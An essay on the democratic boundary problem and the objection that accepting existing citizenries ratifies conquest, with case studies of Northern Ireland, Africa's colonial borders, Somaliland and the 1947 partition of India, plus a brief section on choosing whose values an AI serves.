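# Conquest, Colonial Borders and the Choice of Whose Values an AI Serves

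## Who belongs to the people that decides, and the answer taken from history

Democracy is rule by the people, so every democratic decision depends on who counts as the people. Political theorists use the Greek word *demos* for those entitled to take part in a democratic decision, and they have had trouble saying who should belong to it. Almost everyone uses the same working answer, that the citizens of each existing state decide for that state. This means taking the demos from history, accepting existing citizenries without a theory that justifies them.

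Armies, colonial ministries and partition commissions drew many of the world's borders, and conquest, expulsion and settlement did much to determine who lived inside them when elections were first held. The objection from conquest is that anyone who accepts the present citizenries also ratifies the wars, colonisation and partitions that produced them. The objection is mainly about states, but it also applies to artificial intelligence, because the designers of an AI that serves the values of "the public" or of "humanity" have to say who that includes.

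### Which electorate for Northern Ireland?

The philosopher Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* starts with Northern Ireland. In 1998, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held separate referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland. Voters in Great Britain did not take part; their government acted for them. An old-style unionist, who wants Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have rejected both electorates because they depend on the border that the British Parliament drew when it partitioned Ireland in 1920, a border the nationalist regards as gerrymandering on an international scale. Both can be equally sincere democrats. The choice of electorate also matters because support differed between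 communities. By an estimate Arrhenius cites, 96% of Catholics but only 52% of Protestants supported the agreement.

A vote on who should vote cannot settle the question, because it needs an electorate of its own. The unionist and the nationalist will disagree about that electorate for the same reasons they disagreed before, since each can guess how each candidate electorate would choose. A third vote, to fix the electorate for the second, would raise the same dispute, and so on without end. Choosing a demos democratically requires an earlier demos to do the choosing, which theorists call the democratic boundary problem. Something other than a vote has to stop the regress. In 1998 the two governments and the Northern Irish parties stopped it by negotiating.

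Secession disputes in Quebec, Scotland and Catalonia have the same structure, as do much smaller disputes. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, and many people thought the suburban commuters who would pay the charge should have been able to vote too.

Frederick Whelan, who named the boundary problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries, because a group must be defined before it can use any method to make decisions. The American political scientist Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy almost totally neglected the question, and in 1989 he came to much the same conclusion as Whelan.

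The regress alone does not justify so bleak a conclusion. Song (2012) points out in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that the circle is vicious only if democracy is purely a procedure. If people value the procedure because it treats them as equals, then equality can count for or against a proposed demos without a vote. Arrhenius similarly separates democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, from democracy as a method for making decisions. One can use the ideal to compare electorates that the method could never have picked. So voting cannot settle every question about who belongs to the demos, but people can still argue about who ought to belong.

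### Affected or subjected

Most of that argument has been about two principles. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a decision binds, or whom the decision-maker can coerce into obeying, should have one. Both explain why it was wrong to deny women the vote. The all-affected principle also seems to explain why people living just across a border have a complaint when the neighbouring state builds a nuclear power station beside it.

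Being affected by a decision often gives a person no claim to help make it, which is a problem for the all-affected principle. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, the Oxford political theorist Miller (2020) points out that a job appointment matters most to the candidates, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee consider them fairly, and Miller argues that this is what affected people are owed in general. The principle also cannot produce a lasting border. Each decision affects a different set of people, so the principle would require a new demos for every decision, as Song objects, and some of its defenders accept that it would ultimately enfranchise more or less the whole world.

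The all-subjected principle is harder to dismiss. Coercive laws make some ways of living possible and rule out others, and a vote gives the people under those laws some protection against domination. But the principle can identify who is subject to a government only by taking that government as given. In 1998, United Kingdom law bound the residents of Belfast and Birmingham, but did not bind the residents of Dublin in anything like the same way, so for Northern Ireland the principle points to an electorate of the whole United Kingdom. This is the unionist's answer, and the principle supports it only because the United Kingdom already governed Northern Ireland. More generally, when a state annexes a province, the inhabitants become its subjects, and the principle then supports their claim to vote in that state but gives no support to a claim to leave it.

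Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and Its Kin*, argues that the demos is in principle unbounded, embracing the consequence that worries the others. He also warns against replacing historical borders with the borders of "real" peoples. He argues that theorists who look for a people that exists before politics fall back on a cultural nation, and because they cannot fix the limits of a culture without politics either, they then end up defining the people by ethnicity.

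There may be no general principle that settles who should have a vote. *Who Should Decide?*, a chapter in a 2024 collection on affected interests, defends that view by comparing two votes held in 2016, the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election. Its author, an Italian then living in Britain, could vote in neither. The American result probably mattered more to the author's interests, but exclusion from the Brexit vote felt like the greater wrong. The chapter gives two reasons. Britain could easily have included long-term residents from the European Union, whereas a worldwide American electorate is out of the question. Those residents had also moved to Britain on terms that the referendum threatened to change without giving them a say. The author concedes that the second reason is open to dispute, since every member state always had the right to leave. Still, if it is wrong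 to change the terms of people's lives without giving them a say, annexation is a much clearer example than Brexit.

Miller thinks the all-affected and all-subjected principles both go wrong by treating the boundary problem as one question when it contains three. The domain of a decision is the area and the people to which it applies, though Dahl used the word for the set of persons. The constituency is the persons entitled to take part in making the decision, and the scope is the range of issues on the agenda. Oxford's city council decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but has no power over its health services, and few people find that limit on its scope undemocratic. Ideally, a body of people decides on matters that are properly theirs for the area that they and only they inhabit. When domain, constituency and scope don't match in this way, any of the three can be changed. In Northern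 Ireland, moving the border changes the domain, giving emigrants a vote changes the constituency, and shifting powers from London to Belfast changes the scope. Both principles deal with constituency. The objection from conquest is primarily about domain, but it also concerns constituency because whoever fixes the domain has largely fixed who will be inside it.

### Keeping the units that exist

If no vote can pick the demos and no principle of inclusion draws a border, one might conclude that the choice of units is largely arbitrary. Miller describes two responses. The radical response is to treat every demos as permanently open to challenge, above all from the people it excludes. The conservative response is to keep existing units, particularly nation-states. Conservatives admit that the boundaries of these states are mostly accidents of history, but argue that redrawing them would only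 replace one arbitrary line with another.

Miller names nobody who holds the conservative answer, and the writers who come near it do not fully adopt it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, writing in 1942, left it to every people to define itself. If a society excludes dissenters, women or a race from the vote, outsiders may disapprove, but on his view they should not call it undemocratic. Dahl replied, in a passage Song quotes, that by this standard Britain was arguably a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. He added that the American South was plainly undemocratic towards its black population. Schumpeter was discussing exclusion within a society whose limits he took for granted. After a conquest, his rule would let whoever now controls the society define the people.

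Whelan and Dahl held that democratic theory cannot settle boundaries. This is the conservative's premise, but neither of them supplies the conservative's conclusion that boundaries should stay where they are. Whelan concluded that people should claim less for democracy. Someone can accept Whelan's whole argument and still think that justice or a treaty requires a border to move.

Song comes closest to the conservative's conclusion, but for different reasons. She argues that the territory of the modern state should bound the demos because states secure the equal rights that democracy requires, are the main site of the solidarity that makes people willing to deliberate together, and tie representatives to identifiable constituents. These are good reasons to have territorial states, but they would apply equally well if the border were fifty miles further east.

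Miller replies to the conservative that people have redrawn boundaries in the past in ways that served democracy, typically where the old ones held together populations that found it hard to live as one people, and that there is no reason to think this process is over. The remedy was sometimes a new unit within a federation and sometimes outright secession. Miller names no case in support, although Norway's peaceful separation from Sweden in 1905 seems to fit. The reply does refute the claim that all lines are equally arbitrary, because some lines work better than others even if nobody voted for any of them. It does not address how often redrawing goes well, or how much harm it does when it goes badly, and that harm was probably always the conservative's best argument. Miller also sees a danger on the radical side, because a demos under constant challenge may not hold together long enough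 to make coherent decisions.

Miller replaces both answers with a test drawn from democratic values. Boundaries should enclose people who can be political equals and who feel some solidarity with one another. Equality means an equal chance to influence outcomes over a long run of decisions, so it requires a stable membership and fails where the same majority wins every time. Solidarity leads people to obey laws they voted against, and it restrains majorities from imposing policies that a minority could not live with. Existing states will often pass this test. Miller grants that their shapes are accidents, but he thinks they are justified because they now enclose people capable of living together as equals. States fail the test where one cultural group decides everything its own way, and there is then a democratic case for new boundaries.

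This is a better defence of existing borders than the conservative's, but it has an awkward feature that Miller does not discuss. Because the test applies to the population inside the border today, by itself it can favour a conqueror who expelled or killed nearly all the original inhabitants over one who left half of them in place. The first, by filling the land with settlers who trust each other, may have created a demos that passes easily, while the second has created a divided society that may well fail. One can add a principle of historical justice to prevent this. Miller does say that a full theory of boundaries must include considerations from outside democratic theory, though those he mentions are a shared identity and economic self-sufficiency.

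### The objection, step by step

The conservative's phrase "accidents of history" covers both a river that happened to make a convenient frontier and a war of annexation. Those who raise the objection from conquest insist that the two are different.

1. Taking the demos from history gives the right to decide to the citizens of existing states, inside existing borders.
2. Unjust wars, colonisation and partitions produced many of those borders and citizenries.
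3. Whoever gives people a right to decide on the basis of a situation that injustice produced ratifies that injustice.
4. A just rule for choosing the demos does not ratify injustice.
5. Therefore taking the demos from history is not a just rule for choosing the demos.

Few people would dispute step 2. David Hume made a broader claim in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He wrote that almost all governments, whether of his day or on record, began in usurpation or conquest or both, without any pretence of fair consent. Hume was attacking philosophers who based political authority on an original agreement between rulers and ruled. He still thought subjects owed their governments allegiance, because society could not survive without it.

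If Hume is right that nearly every government began in conquest or usurpation, the objection applies to nearly every demos and leaves no innocent one to use instead. Undoing one conquest will often just restore the results of an earlier one. But this shows only that there is no clean starting point for everyone. Particular wrongs still have identifiable victims or heirs, and some of them are asking for something specific, such as a vote, a piece of land or a separate state. Where someone could meet such a claim, the bad history of all borders is a poor reason to refuse it.

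John Rawls gave the best-known reply to step 3 in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that the historical arbitrariness of boundaries does not mean that their role cannot be justified. Without a world state, there have to be boundaries somewhere. Their role is to make a particular people responsible for a particular territory, which includes looking after its environment and keeping the population within what it can support. A people can carry that responsibility however the border came about.

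This is logically sound, and it defeats any version of the objection that infers a bad institution from a bad origin alone. But Rawls justifies only the existence of borders and the job they do. He does not show that this border should run here, or that these people rather than the ones they displaced should have charge of the land, which would require a theory of territorial rights. His point about arbitrariness also doesn't answer the objector's complaint, which is about wrongdoing. If someone steals your coin, you have a claim to it even though it is arbitrary whether the coin lands heads or tails.

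### What "ratify" can mean

The objection depends on the word "ratify" in steps 3 and 4, and the word has at least three senses:

- approving the original wrong, by treating the conquest or partition as if it had been rightful;
- leaving its benefits where they fell, so that the land, the majority or the votes stay with those who gained them;
- closing off repair, so that the losers or their descendants can no longer obtain a remedy, or even a hearing.

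If step 3 uses the word "approving", it is false, because people often run elections inside a border while condemning the war that drew it. Hume and Rawls both give reasons for living with a border that imply no praise for its makers. If step 3 instead uses "leaving the benefits", it is much more plausible, because an election on the existing roll leaves the existing majority in charge. Step 4 then becomes the doubtful one, since justice may sometimes permit leaving things as they are. Miller's test is one attempt to say when. Another is the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's claim of supersession, that changed circumstances can make a situation just even though it arose from an injustice. Even if some such argument succeeds for a given border today, it would not show that anyone may bar the question from being raised again, because circumstances can change again.

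Conversely, a government could apologise for an annexation, pay compensation, and demand in return a treaty under which the other side gives up its claim for ever. The apology would withdraw the government's approval and the compensation would move some of the benefits, but the treaty would close off repair more firmly than if the government had never apologised.

The Good Friday Agreement left Northern Ireland's 1920 border in place, so in one sense it ratified partition and let those who had benefited keep the benefits. But it did not require nationalists to say that partition had been right, and it kept a remedy open, because Northern Ireland is to join a united Ireland if majorities in both parts of the island vote for that. A nationalist might still object that this remedy depends on the electorate that partition created, since a majority of the whole island is not enough without a majority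 in the north. The objection from conquest can therefore be raised against a procedure designed to answer it, which is one reason to ask, case by case, who is entitled to vote.

### The same question for an AI

An AI value target describes whose values, or which values, developers build an AI system to act on. Some targets name people, such as the users, the citizens of a country, or humanity. A developer who polls the citizens of one state to find out how a system should behave has chosen a demos, just as a government does when it draws up an electoral roll. Targets that list principles, such as honesty or the avoidance of harm, mostly postpone the problem of choosing who decides. Somebody still has to choose the list and settle what it means when people disagree, and a rule against harm needs an account of who can be harmed.

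Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a more ambitious target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and reasoned better. The beings whose idealised wishes the machine would work out and combine are called the extrapolation base. The designers have to specify this base, which might be everyone alive or some narrower group, before the machine begins. They cannot leave the choice to the extrapolation, because what the idealised group would want may depend on who is in it. This is the same regress as in the Northern Irish case. Idealisation might well lead the heirs of a conquest to want to give something back. But only the wishes of those in the base are idealised, and if the designers took the base from existing citizenries,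 a past expulsion could already have determined who was in it.

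## Africa's colonial borders, kept at independence

European governments divided Africa among themselves in little more than a generation, and most of the states that replaced their colonies have kept the colonial borders. These borders are the obvious example for the objection from conquest, but they also supply the most serious reply to it, because most of the leaders who decided to keep them had been colonial subjects themselves. If the people who suffered a wrong accept its results, outsiders are in a poor position to complain that accepting them ratifies the wrong.

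### How Europeans drew the borders

European powers drew most of Africa's colonial borders after the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, although many people learn at school that diplomats drew the map there. The conference met because France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium were competing for the mouth of the Congo. It set only the borders of Leopold's own colony, the Congo Free State, and most of those later changed. In *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) traced the history of all 107 borders on the final colonial map. In 1887, two years after the conference closed, only 31% of them existed in even a first version, and 7% in their final one. The median year was 1891 for a border's first version and 1908 for its final one.

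The delay gave Europeans time to learn about the places they were dividing, and they had a selfish reason to learn. Under a convention among the powers, a government that held a treaty with an African ruler could claim all the land under that ruler. British agents signed about one such treaty a year between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year in the decade after that. Each power then tried to show that the domain of the ruler who had signed its treaty was large, and its rivals tried to show the opposite.

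The border between Nigeria and Niger began with a treaty that Britain signed with the Caliph of Sokoto in 1885. In 1890 France accepted that Britain should have whatever belonged to Sokoto. The two governments knew little about the area, so they drew a straight line from the Niger River to Lake Chad. France later found out that Maradi and Zinder, to the north, were independent of the caliphate. It used this fact to obtain them in a 1904 treaty, along with a route through inhabited country between its possessions.

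Africans sometimes changed where the borders went. A 1922 proposal for dividing German East Africa put Gisaka, a region of Rwanda, on the British side to make room for a railway. The Rwandan king, the Belgians and the Catholic Church campaigned together and got Gisaka back. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896 and then negotiated its own borders with the European powers, gaining much disputed land.

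So "arbitrary" is the wrong word for many of these borders. This does not help the conservative who defends them as accidents of history. If anything, it strengthens the objection from conquest, since Europeans chose the lines deliberately and for their own benefit. Following an old frontier did not make a border consensual either. France had a treaty with the state of Futa Jalon, in modern Guinea, from 1881, but still defeated it militarily in 1896. Britain deposed the Sultan of Darfur before it settled the border between Sudan and Chad with France in 1919.

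### The pledge of 1964

African nationalists had meant to undo the colonial borders. Touval (1967) writes in *The Organization of African Unity and African Borders* that hostility to these borders was a constant theme of anticolonial politics, and that nationalists blamed them for destroying an earlier African unity. In 1958 a conference of African political movements in Accra called for the early abolition or adjustment of the "artificial frontiers" that imperial powers had drawn.

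Six years later the heads of state of the Organisation of African Unity met in Cairo and pledged to respect "the borders existing on their achievement of national independence". The preamble of their resolution, *AHG/Res. 16(I) Border Disputes Among African States* (1964), gives as reasons that border problems were a grave and permanent cause of dissension and that outsiders were manoeuvring to divide African states. It also gives as a reason that the existing borders were a "tangible reality", but does not describe them as fair.

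The leaders had just seen a border dispute lead to war, between Morocco and Algeria in October 1963. Wild, in *The Organization of African Unity and the Algerian-Moroccan Border Conflict*, calls that war the first test of the Organisation's machinery for keeping the peace. In February 1964 the Organisation's ministers dealt with the border dispute between Ethiopia and Somalia in *CM/Res. 16 (II)*, and with incidents on Somalia's disputed border with Kenya in *Dispute Between Somalia and Kenya* (1964). Most member governments had a boundary dispute of their own, and a government that claimed its kin across a border could expect a neighbour to make the same kind of claim against it.

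Only Somalia and Morocco voted against the pledge. Somalia wanted what is now Djibouti and the Somali-inhabited parts of Ethiopia and Kenya. Morocco claimed parts of Algeria, all of Mauritania, and Western Sahara, which was still Spanish. *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, which the Somali jurist Abdulqawi Yusuf attached to a 2013 judgment of the International Court of Justice, takes the two votes as evidence of the pledge's purpose. He argues that it was meant mainly to discourage annexation by force, secession, and claims to kin or ancestral land in other states.

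Somalia's case was a pure form of the objection from conquest, since Britain, France, Italy and the Ethiopian empire had divided a single people among them. Its weakness was that the remedy required taking land from neighbours that would not give it up. Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977 to take the Ogaden region, and lost. It still dissented in 1986, when it entered a reservation to the Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on Peace and Security in Africa*, which recalled the Cairo pledge.

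### From a Roman lawsuit to a rule about borders

Lawyers usually discuss Africa's borders in terms of *uti possidetis*, the rule of international law that a new state keeps the administrative borders it had before independence. The phrase is Latin for "as you possess" and comes from a Roman procedure for land disputes.

Proving ownership in Rome could be very hard, because for a long time Roman law had no system of written title. So when two people claimed the same field, the praetor, the magistrate in charge of such suits, decided who should hold it in the meantime. He favoured whoever had possession, unless that person had taken the field from the other by force or stealth, or had been given it by the other as a temporary favour. This decision did not settle ownership, so the loser could still sue for the land as its owner, but now had the burden of proof.

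The exception for force applied only when the possessor had used force against the other party to the suit. Driving out someone else did not count in that suit, although that person could bring a separate case.

In the eighteenth century, Portuguese diplomats borrowed the idea to justify Portugal's expansion in South America against Spain, which broadly accepted it in the Treaty of Madrid in 1750. In its new use, a provisional ruling about possession became a permanent title. Because the dispute was between two European crowns, the indigenous peoples both had dispossessed were now the third party. Force used against them did not count against either crown's claim, and unlike the third party in Roman law, they had no court in which to bring their own case.

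When Spain's American colonies became independent in the early nineteenth century, they adopted a different version, *uti possidetis juris*, "as you possess in law", under which legal title under Spanish law mattered more than who held the ground. Yusuf describes two purposes. One was to keep foreign empires out by treating even unexplored land as the property of whichever republic had succeeded to the Spanish province it belonged to. The other was to set borders between the republics by turning the old provincial lines into international frontiers. Brazil, which had inherited Portugal's claims and shared no common colonial law with its neighbours, kept relying on actual possession.

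### The Court's answer on self-determination

The leading judgment on keeping colonial borders in Africa came from a dispute between Mali and Burkina Faso, formerly Upper Volta, over a strip of land around a chain of seasonal pools called the Béli. The two governments agreed in 1983 to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, fought a short war over the land at Christmas 1985, and received the judgment a year later.

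Both countries had belonged to French West Africa. Until 1960, the line that the judges had to find was an administrative boundary inside one empire, and the French government could create or abolish the colonies on either side of it. It abolished Upper Volta in 1932, divided the territory among neighbouring colonies, and restored the colony in 1947, so no Upper Volta would have existed to inherit a border if independence had come in 1940.

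The International Court of Justice (1986) did not need to defend the rule in general, because the two governments had already agreed to respect the colonial frontier, but it did so anyway. It held that *uti possidetis* is a general principle that applies wherever colonies gain independence. Its purpose is to keep new states from fighting each other over frontiers once the colonial power has left. The principle "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands", so a new state receives its territory as it stood on the day of independence.

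The judges admitted that keeping the colonial borders conflicts outright, at first sight, with the right of peoples to self-determination. But they said many people thought it the wisest course because it protected the independence that African peoples had won through great sacrifice. They added that African states had deliberately consented to the colonial frontiers and had taken that consent into account when they interpreted self-determination.

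The first answer is an argument about peace, and its strength depends on how likely redrawing the borders was to lead to war. The second is weaker because self-determination is a right of peoples, and the judges relied on the consent of states. That consent would settle the matter only if each government could speak for every people inside its borders, which a divided people denies. Suedi (2023), in *Self-determination in territorial disputes before the International Court of Justice*, finds that the Court's practice in such cases still gives local populations no part in deciding where a boundary should run.

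The American lawyer Steven Ratner made the best-known criticism of the rule in "Drawing a Better Line" (1996), after diplomats had applied it to the republics of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. He mainly objected to this extension of the rule beyond decolonisation. He argued that internal and international boundaries serve different purposes. Governments draw internal lines for convenience, assuming that people can cross them freely and that one central government governs both sides. Turning such a line into an international border can leave a large minority in a state it never expected to live in. It also encourages separatists who control an administrative unit, and it gives leaders an excuse not to discuss even small adjustments. Ratner wanted them to ask how old a line was, how it came about, and whether the states on either side would be viable.

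Yusuf cites an estimate that only a quarter of African boundaries were administrative lines within one empire, like the one between Mali and Burkina Faso. Most of the others had separated the territories of different colonial powers, so they were international borders well before independence. Ratner's point that administrative lines and international borders serve different purposes has less force for these, but his worry about stranded minorities applies to both kinds.

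### Measuring the harm

Keeping the borders would be easier to defend if they did little damage. In "Artificial States" (2011), the economists Alberto Alesina, William Easterly and Janina Matuszeski looked for damage across the world. They used two measures of how artificial a country is. One is the share of its people who belong to an ethnic group that a border splits. The other is how straight its borders are, reasoning that local geography and history tend to produce crooked ones. Countries that scored as more artificial tended to be poorer and worse governed.

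In "The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa" (2016), Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou laid modern borders over the anthropologist George Murdock's 1959 map of more than 800 ethnic homelands. They counted a homeland as split if at least a tenth of it lay in a second country, and about a quarter of the homelands were. In records of political violence from 1997 to 2013, violence was more frequent, more deadly and longer-lasting in split homelands than in unsplit ones. Neighbouring countries also sent troops into split homelands more often, and governments were more likely to discriminate against split groups.

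This is stronger evidence than a comparison of whole countries, but it assumes that borders split some groups and missed others more or less by chance. If they did, the later difference in violence is probably an effect of the border. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked this assumption and found that split and unsplit homelands were alike in most respects, apart from their size and the presence of lakes and rivers.

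Paine and colleagues dispute the assumption. They argue that Murdock's map is unsuited to the question because it shows ethnic groups rather than states, so they mapped 46 precolonial African states themselves. They then divided the continent into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across, and identified which ones contain a modern border.

| What the square contains | Chance of a border without it | Chance with it |
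|---|---|---|
| One of Africa's ten longest rivers | 14.2% | 31.3% |
| One of its ten largest lakes | 14.4% | 50.0% |
| The frontier of a precolonial state | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| Only the interior of a precolonial state | 16.0% | 6.6% |

The figures for states are adjusted for geography and many other differences between squares. Treaties and diplomatic histories support the statistics. Paine and colleagues found that an older political frontier directly affected 66 of the 107 borders, and that 47 of these involved the frontier of an African state. Alesina and colleagues had written that 80% of African borders follow lines of latitude or longitude, but Paine and colleagues found that such lines are the main feature of 18% of borders, and that straight lines of any sort are the main feature of 37%. These are shares of the number of borders, not of their length, which may explain part of the gap.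 Straight lines are the main feature of 78% of borders in deserts and 24% elsewhere, so a link between straight borders and poverty might partly be a link between deserts and poverty.

Europeans mostly kept kingdoms whole and split peoples who had no central government. The Yoruba states all ended up inside Nigeria, although part of the wider Yoruba cultural area lies outside it. This pattern complicates the finding about violence but does not refute it, since peoples without a central state might have had a different history after independence even if no border had divided them. Paine and colleagues agree that splitting groups did harm, and say they are not questioning any particular study. They allow in *African Borders*, a short summary of their work published by the African Economic History Network, that some divisions may have been close to random, such as the one along the straight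 border between Kenya and Tanzania.

Houle and Conroy-Krutz argue that partition disrupted the ethnic groups it divided and left their members less attached to their ethnicity than members of undivided groups. This puts a popular explanation of the harm in doubt too, namely that people divided by a border cling to their kin on the other side and care less about their own country.

*Endogenous Colonial Borders* distinguishes splitting a group between countries from forcing together groups with no shared political history, which researchers call suffocation. It holds that suffocation has had too little attention. Its most important claim for the objection from conquest is that precolonial states were too few and too small to form the basis of most colonies, so almost any map with fewer than several hundred countries would have merged some peoples and divided others. If this is right, much of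 the damage came from imposing large territorial states at all, and more careful border-drawing could not have prevented it.

That makes redrawing the borders look less promising as a remedy, but it doesn't lessen the wrong of imposing them. None of these studies compares the borders Africa kept with borders it might have adopted in 1964, and it is hard to see how one could.

### Who accepted the borders?

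Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, gave the best-known defence of the 1964 decision at the Security Council on 21 February 2022, hours after Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine. He said that colonial powers had drawn Africa's borders from distant capitals, with no regard for the old nations they cut apart, and that people in every African country have kin across the border. He thought the new states would still be fighting bloody wars if they had pursued ethnic or religious unity. He said they kept the borders "not because our borders satisfied us" but because they wanted to build something greater in peace. He hoped that economic and political integration would achieve some of what redrawing the borders would have.

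Kimani plainly did not approve of the conquest, and Yusuf makes a similar argument about the law. He denies that African governments meant to ratify the Berlin Conference's General Act or to accept colonial law as the source of their title to territory, and he points out that no official document of the Organisation or its successor, the African Union, mentions *uti possidetis*. On his reading, the pledge put the borders in a "holding pattern": no state may move them by force, but neighbours may move them by agreement, and closer union may one day make them matter less. The pledge therefore also left room for repair, at least between governments.

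Still, keeping the borders left the gains and losses of partition roughly as they were. Whether acceptance makes that just depends on who accepted it, and Kimani's own country, Kenya, is an awkward example. In 1962 a British commission visited Kenya's Northern Frontier District and found that its Somali inhabitants overwhelmingly wanted to join Somalia. Britain left the district in Kenya, as Kenya's nationalist leaders wished, and after independence in 1963 the new government fought Somali insurgents there for about four years. When the government made the Cairo pledge, it accepted a border that favoured it and that the Somalis who lost by it had opposed.

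Ethiopia fits the argument even less well. It had negotiated its borders with the European powers and acquired the Ogaden through its own expansion, so accepting the existing borders let it keep territory it had taken.

Some populations did get a vote, mainly in the trust territories, which European powers governed under United Nations supervision. In 1956 the voters of British Togoland chose to join the colony that soon became Ghana. Most voters in the southern districts, where the Ewe people lived, opposed this, but the United Nations went by the overall total. In the British Cameroons in 1961, the United Nations counted the north and south separately, and the north joined Nigeria while the south joined Cameroon. Counting Togoland by district could have produced a different border, so even a fair vote required a decision about which electorate to use.

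Defenders of the pledge can reply that no map would have had everyone's consent, and that asking each community would have led to endless secessions. This may well be true, but it is an argument from the danger of the alternative, and it would be just as strong if nobody had consented. The consent of African governments gives each of them a duty to the others not to seize land, and it gives outsiders a strong reason not to redraw Africa on Africans' behalf. But it did not waive the claims of Kenya's Somalis or of the southern Ewe, because those claims did not belong to the governments that consented.

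### Eritrea, South Sudan and Somaliland

Katanga tried to secede from the Congo in 1960 and Biafra from Nigeria in 1967, but both failed. Two later secessions succeeded, and a third has lasted 35 years with almost no recognition.

Eritrea had been an Italian colony. The United Nations joined it to Ethiopia in a federation in 1952, and the Ethiopian emperor abolished the federation ten years later. Eritrean rebels fought for thirty years and won in 1991, as an allied movement took power in Ethiopia. The new Ethiopian government agreed to a referendum, which United Nations observers monitored in 1993. Only Eritreans voted, including many who lived abroad, and almost all of them chose independence. Eritrea could present its secession as the restoration of a colonial border, so it did little damage to the 1964 principle. But from 1998 to 2000 the two countries fought over where the colonial border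 ran, and tens of thousands died.

South Sudan had no such border to restore, because Britain and Egypt had ruled Sudan as a single territory. In 2005, after two long civil wars, the Sudanese government signed a peace agreement that promised southerners a referendum on independence. In January 2011, nearly 99% voted to leave. The new border followed the provincial boundary as it stood on the day Sudan became independent in 1956. The district of Abyei was to hold its own referendum on which side to join. The official vote has never taken place, because the parties could not agree on whether the Misseriya, who bring their cattle there for part of each year, should be allowed to vote.

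Somaliland has a better claim than South Sudan under the colonial-border rule, but has gained much less recognition. It was a British protectorate, then an independent state for five days in 1960 before it united with the formerly Italian territory to the south to form Somalia. It declared independence again in 1991, after a civil war in which the Somali government bombed Hargeisa, Somaliland's capital. It has had its own elections, currency and army for decades. But it lacks the agreement of the government in Mogadishu, while Eritrea and South Sudan each had the agreement of the state they left.

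In December 2025 Israel became the first member of the United Nations to recognise Somaliland. As of early November 2026 it was still the only one, according to Africanews' *Israel's first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026). Somalia, the African Union and the Arab League have objected, and Somalia's president accuses Israel of wanting a naval base there. In October 2026 President Trump called Somaliland "a totally different country" from Somalia, and crowds in Hargeisa celebrated, but the United States had not recognised Somaliland. The African Union opposes secession because it fears encouraging breakaway movements elsewhere, according to Africanews' *Hundreds celebrate in Somaliland's capital after Trump comments* (2026).

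Somaliland and Somalia can both appeal to the 1964 pledge, because its wording does not settle which independence counts. Somaliland can point to its border on 26 June 1960, and Somalia to its border after the union on 1 July. Yusuf's reading favours Somalia, since he takes the pledge to protect the territory of the states that joined the Organisation, and he gives the Somali union as an example. Somalia voted against the pledge because colonial borders divided Somalis, but it now needs the principle behind the pledge to prevent a the return of a colonial border between them.

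Many people in Somaliland's eastern region of Sool want to belong to Somalia, and in 2023 local fighters drove Somaliland's army out of Las Anod, the regional capital. Somaliland claims the town because it lay inside the British protectorate.

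## The border drawn through British India in 1947

The best argument for keeping Africa's colonial borders was the danger of moving them. In British India, politicians drew a new border in about ten weeks, between the announcement of partition on 3 June 1947 and independence in mid-August. Partition had a respectable democratic case. Muslims were about a quarter of the population, and the Muslim League, led by Muhammad Ali Jinnah, argued that Hindus would always outvote them in a single state. Miller thinks boundaries fail when the same majority wins every time, so his test would give the League's argument some weight. Britain had also brought these peoples under one government largely by conquest. If redrawing an unjust border can fix it, partition should have been one of the cases most likely to succeed. Instead, it led to one of the largest forced migrations in history and to so much killing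 that historians still disagree on the number of dead.

### Who voted for partition?

There was no India-wide vote on partition. The dispute over where to draw the border was mostly about Bengal and Punjab, two large provinces with modest Muslim majorities. Under the British plan, recorded in Hansard (1947), each province's assembly, excluding its European members, was to meet in two parts, one representing the Muslim-majority districts and the other representing the rest. If either part voted to divide the province, Britain would do so.

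| Votes for and against partition | Muslim-majority districts | Other districts | Both parts added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 20 June | 35 for, 106 against | 58 for, 21 against | 93 for, 127 against |
| Punjab, 23 June | 27 for, 69 against | 50 for, 22 against | 77 for, 91 against |

Most legislators in both Bengal and Punjab opposed partition, but the provinces were divided anyway. If a majority of each full assembly had decided the question, both provinces would have stayed united and joined Pakistan.

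Each party wanted the unit in which it would win. The League denied that a majority of all India could bind the Muslims, but it thought a majority of all Bengal could bind Bengal's Hindus. The Indian National Congress, the mainly Hindu party of Jawaharlal Nehru, had argued for one India but now supported dividing two of India's provinces. Another vote could not have settled which of them was right, as the dispute over Northern Ireland's electorate has already shown. Britain settled the dispute by choosing the half-provinces as the voting units. These halves existed only for the vote, so legislators had to sit as if their province were already divided to decide whether to divide it.

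They also voted without knowing where the border would be. Britain set up the commissions that drew it only after the assemblies had decided (Banglapedia, *Radcliffe Award*; Cheema 2000, *The Politics of the Punjab Boundary Award*). A Hindu legislator from Khulna, in southern Bengal, could vote for partition believing that Khulna would be in India, and then find it in Pakistan. Legislators also could not vote for an independent, united Bengal, which some Hindu and Muslim leaders had proposed that spring.

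Property, tax and education requirements limited the electorate that chose these legislators in 1946 to roughly a seventh of the population. Muslims voted separately from Hindus for reserved seats, so a candidate for a Muslim seat did not need Hindu votes. *The 1947 Partition* (Chester 2002) notes that many historians trace the roots of partition to the British reforms of 1909, which introduced separate electorates.

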